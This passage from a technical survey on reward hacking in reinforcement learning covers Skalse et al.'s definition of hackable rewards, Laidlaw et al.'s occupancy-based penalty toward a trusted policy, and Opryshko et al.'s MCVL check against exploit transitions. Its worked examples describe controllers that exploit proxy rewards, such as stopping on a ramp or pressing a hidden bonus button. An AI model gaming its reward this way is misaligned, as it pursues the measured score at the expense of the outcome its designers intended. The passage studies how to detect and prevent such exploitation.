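Larger networks lowered the risk but gave more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks must have given more extra insulin than this for each visit they avoided. This is a mild case of reward exploitation, because the patient's health improved and a patient with good insurance might prefer the treatment.

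The cost rose gradually, presumably because a controller can increase a dose a little at a time, whereas a car either merges or does not. In the pandemic task, where the true objective did drop suddenly, larger networks imposed restrictions before many people were visibly ill. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the proxy did not account for the political damage that restrictions may cause when there is no obvious threat.

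### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy is certain to be safe. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards rank in opposite order:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, improving the proxy return can never lower the true return.

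Suppose a car meets light traffic once and heavy traffic once, and each time it can either wait, which earns nothing, or merge. Merging is truly worth 2 points in light traffic and 1 in heavy traffic, but the proxy gives 1 point in both cases.

| Policy | Chance of merging in light traffic | Chance of merging in heavy traffic | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always merge | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
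| Merge only in light traffic | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Merge only in heavy traffic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never merge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merge in heavy traffic, rarely in light | 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The first four policies are *deterministic*, meaning they always choose the same action in the same situation. The proxy never reverses the true order of these four, although it gives the same return to two that differ in true return. The last policy is *stochastic* because it chooses at random in light traffic. It has a higher proxy return than the policy of merging only in light traffic (1.1 against 1) but a lower true return (1.2 against 2), so the two rewards are hackable.

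If $p$ and $q$ are the chances of merging in light and heavy traffic, the true return is $2p + q$ and the proxy return is $p + q$. Lowering $p$ by 0.2 and raising $q$ by 0.3 raises the proxy return by 0.1 but lowers the true return by 0.1. Such a trade is possible whenever the two rewards weight the situations in different proportions.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version for systems with finitely many states and actions. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and action, with the rewards as weights. Over all stochastic policies, two rewards therefore avoid ranking any pair of policies in opposite orders only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. A proxy that ranks all policies correctly is as hard to write as the true reward, and a proxy that gives them all the same return gives no guidance for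 training. Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy return does not avoid the problem, because small changes in policy can still raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

For any finite set of policies that differ in what they visit, a useful safe proxy exists, but a change in the true rewards can make it unsafe. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 2 points. A proxy that gives 1 point per room is safe. If the third room's true value is 3 points instead, the proxy is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms (true value 2.5) above cleaning only the third.

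A hackable pair of rewards may still do little harm. In the merging example, always merging is best under both rewards, and a policy within 0.1 points of the best proxy return loses at most 0.2 points of true return. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since a hackable reward will not necessarily be exploited. They conclude that designers have to limit which policies training can reach, limit how hard it optimises, or avoid optimising a reward.

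### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) keeps the controller close to a trusted policy, $\pi_0$, that already behaves acceptably, such as an imitation of human drivers. Imitating recorded motion similarly keeps simulated walkers near known behaviour. The paper also defines a hackable proxy relative to $\pi_0$. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that $\pi_0$ visits, and it is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than $\pi_0$.

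The merging example is safe by this definition, because no trusted policy could beat always merging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition to show that its corrected rewards are safe, and describes the definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

The correlation between proxy and true reward depends on whose behaviour is measured. For the merging task, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation over runs of their own controllers. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one over individual steps of a policy that imitates human drivers, for whom higher speeds usually go with shorter commutes.

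They measure closeness by the *occupancy measure*, the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state taking each action:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

The difference between two occupancy measures is given by the $\chi^2$ divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\bigl(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)\bigr)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}$$

which is large if the new policy often visits something that the trusted policy rarely visits. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, $R$ the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy, with standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ under the trusted policy. If $J$ is the average reward over the occupancy measure, then

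$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward. The right side is the improvement in proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the trusted policy, all divided by $\rho$. Suppose $\rho = 0.8$, $\chi^2 = 0.25$ and the proxy reward rises by 0.4 standard deviations. The penalty is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, so the true reward rises by at least $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$ standard deviations. At $\rho = 0.5$ the penalty would be 0.43, which is more than the 0.4 rise in proxy reward, so the bound would no longer guarantee an improvement.

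The bound also requires that the new policy visit only states and actions that the trusted one sometimes visits, so it cannot be used to approve a good manoeuvre that human drivers never perform. Calculating $\rho$ requires the true reward, so in practice designers have to estimate $\rho$ from a labelled sample or guess it. Even where a better policy exists, the bound may not guarantee any improvement.

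The $\chi^2$ divergence penalises unfamiliar situations much more heavily than the more common KL divergence. If a policy spends 10% of its time in a condition where the trusted policy spends 0.1%, and the two otherwise behave alike, the KL divergence is 0.37 and the $\chi^2$ divergence is 9.8. At $\rho = 0.8$, the proxy reward would then have to rise by about 1.9 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

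### How small changes in action add up

A simpler method would penalise differences between the two policies' action probabilities, as developers of language models commonly do. But a small difference at every step can produce a very different trajectory. A controller that gives 0.01 units too little insulin every five minutes leaves the patient 2.88 units short after a day. If one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, this shortfall leaves glucose 144 mg/dL too high unless later doses correct for it. In the insulin task, Laidlaw and colleagues found a controller that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy, but the patient's glucose was often far outside the healthy range.

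The same can happen with rare actions. Suppose that at each step on the ramp, a trusted driver stops permanently with probability 0.01%, and a learned policy does so with probability 1%. Their action probabilities differ by about one percentage point. The traffic runs in one of Pan and colleagues' tests last 270 steps. Over that many steps, the trusted driver would stop in 2.7% of runs and the learned policy in 93%. The trusted driver would spend about 1.3% of the time stopped and the learned policy about 66%, so their occupancy measures differ greatly.

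Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities can provide a guarantee like theirs. However the designer scales the penalty, there is some system in which a policy improves the penalised score but does worse than the trusted policy on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent at $\gamma = 0$, because the return then ignores the states an action leads to.

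Pan and colleagues had already met this difficulty when they tried to detect bad controllers by comparing their action probabilities with those of a trusted one. For the merging task, they had 23 controllers, 7 of them problematic. The average difference from the trusted controller was larger for a problematic controller than for an acceptable one in only 53% to 55% of pairs, depending on the formula. This was barely better than guessing, although the same measures reached 89% in another traffic task.

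### Results on the control tasks

To apply the occupancy penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the trusted policy's. At each step, the program subtracts an amount from the reward that increases with how much more often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action than the trusted policy does.

They tested this on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks, but swapped the true and proxy objectives in the insulin task, so that the true objective is the patient's health and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and numbers closer to zero are better. Both penalties use the $\chi^2$ divergence.

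| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In all three tasks, the occupancy penalty prevented exploitation and improved on the trusted policy. It achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. In the pandemic task, a version that used only states and the KL divergence achieved 21%. The penalty on action probabilities worked nearly as well in traffic, but even at its best it did not improve on the trusted policy in the other two tasks.

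Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward for each method, but a designer could not identify that strength without measuring the true reward. The choice of strength affected the results in traffic, where half the best strength gave a similar median, but the runs varied so widely that some must have exploited the proxy. A quarter of the best strength gave a median of −54.35. Under the bound, the recommended strength is $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The best strengths in traffic and insulin were about $0.2\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$, which matches that formula only if the correlation $\rho$ is 0.98.

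### When no penalty strength works

The pandemic result suggests that staying close to a trusted policy can prevent most of the possible improvement. Suppose that the trusted policy earns 50 points of proxy reward, the best intended policy earns 60 at a distance of 2, and an exploit earns 100 at a distance of 4. If each unit of distance costs $\lambda$ points, the intended policy beats the trusted one only if

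$$60 - 2\lambda > 50, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda < 5$$

and it beats the exploit only if

$$60 - 2\lambda > 100 - 4\lambda, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda > 20$$

No value of $\lambda$ does both. If the exploit were at a distance of 12, any value between 4 and 5 would work.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, ran this comparison in four grid worlds, with 10 training runs in each. They turned the learned action values into stochastic policies by a smooth weighting (softmax) or by adding 5% random actions. These are the shares of runs in which some penalty strength ranked the intended policy above both of the others:

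| Type of policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random actions, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random actions, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In many cases, then, no penalty strength would both stop the exploit and allow the full improvement. But the test compared three finished policies and did not train any with the penalty. Training might have found a compromise that improved on the trusted policy without exploiting the reward. In their own tomato-watering grid world, Laidlaw and colleagues used an occupancy penalty to raise the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17, slightly above the 8.54 from training on the true reward. Their trusted policy was one trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added,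 so it was already close to a good policy.

### Checking what the controller learns from

Opryshko and colleagues propose Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which needs no trusted policy. It works with algorithms that store each *transition* (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) and train repeatedly on the stored data. MCVL checks suspicious transitions before storing them.

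Training starts from a *seed dataset* that contains no exploits. From it the program learns a critic and a reward model, which predicts the reward for each state and action. When a new reward differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold, the program trains two copies of the controller, one with the new transition and one without. It then runs both copies for $n$ steps and scores each run as

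$$\hat r_0 + \gamma\,\hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\,\hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^n\,\hat q_n$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the reward model's prediction for step $t$ and $\hat q_n$ is the critic's estimate of the return after the run ends.

If the copy that learned from the transition has the lower average score, the program discards the transition and resets the environment.

For example, suppose a robot arm should reach a target but finds a hidden button that gives 50 points. A copy trained on that reward goes to the button instead of the target. The reward model has no record of a reward for the button, so this copy scores lower and the program discards the transition. The copies need many training updates before their behaviour differs enough to compare. When Opryshko and colleagues compared policies before and after a single update, the check did not reliably prevent exploitation.

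The method has a simple guarantee. If the score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true return for both copies, accepting a transition leaves the true return at most $2\varepsilon$ lower than it would be without it. With exact dynamics and enough runs, $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n\varepsilon_Q$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the critic. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, the settings for most of the grid worlds, this is about $15.7\,\varepsilon_R + 0.21\,\varepsilon_Q$. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so small losses could build up, and both errors are measured against a true reward that the designer cannot observe.

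### A robot arm, an ant and a cheetah

Opryshko and colleagues added artificial exploits to three standard simulated robots. They compared the learning algorithm TD3 with and without the checks:

| Robot and task | Added exploit | Training time without checks | With checks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, an arm that moves to a target | 50 points for keeping its tip in a small region for 15 steps | 75 min | 135 min | 1.8 |
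| Ant, a four-legged runner | 10 times the contact force, when force exceeds 400 and speed 3.5 | 68 min | 206 min | 3.0 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 1 point per millimetre of its front tip's depth, when it is below −0.23 m and speed exceeds 6 | 65 min | 272 min | 4.2 |

The bonuses for the two runners imitate sensors that fail during rough or low running. They are large, at least 4,000 points per step for Ant and 230 for HalfCheetah.

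Over 10 runs per robot, ordinary TD3 exploited the bonuses. With the checks, controllers performed about as well as those trained on the true reward, although the average for HalfCheetah was slightly lower. Controllers that stopped learning after the seed data did much worse, so the checks had allowed real improvement.

Opryshko and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which did almost as well. They froze the reward model after training it on the seed data, then trained the controller on its predictions without any checks. This matched training on the true reward in five of seven tasks, including all three robots, so the clean reward model seems to have provided most of the protection here. The checks may have made training slightly more dependable. With them, 2 Ant runs and 1 HalfCheetah run did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward, compared with 3 of each without them.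 The checks mattered much more in the Absent Supervisor grid world, where the frozen model contained errors and the controller exploited the reward when there were no checks.

### What the seed data must contain

Without seed data, MCVL did no better than ordinary training in Box Moving, the grid world used for this test. There, 300 training steps on clean data were enough for every run to avoid the exploit. The robots' seed data came from random movements, which were unlikely to trigger the bonuses. In the grid worlds, random exploration found the exploits quickly, so the researchers had to build versions without them, which is possible only when the exploits are already known.

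Detection also became less reliable when the task looked different from the seed data. In Absent Supervisor, raising the number of supervisors from 1 to 10 changed only the appearance of the grid, but the program then missed some harmful transitions. The method also has to predict what each copy would do. All the main experiments used the true dynamics for this, and only Box Moving was also tested with a learned model. On a real robot, errors in a learned world model would also affect the scores.

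MCVL cannot reject an exploit that the reward model already scores highly. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, where a reward model trained on ordinary play would learn that hitting targets is good. They recommend combining MCVL with better reward design, such as potential-based shaping. Stopping the car on the ramp would probably pass the check for the same reason. A reward model trained on recordings of ordinary driving would learn that a high average speed is good, and stopping the car raises the average speed.
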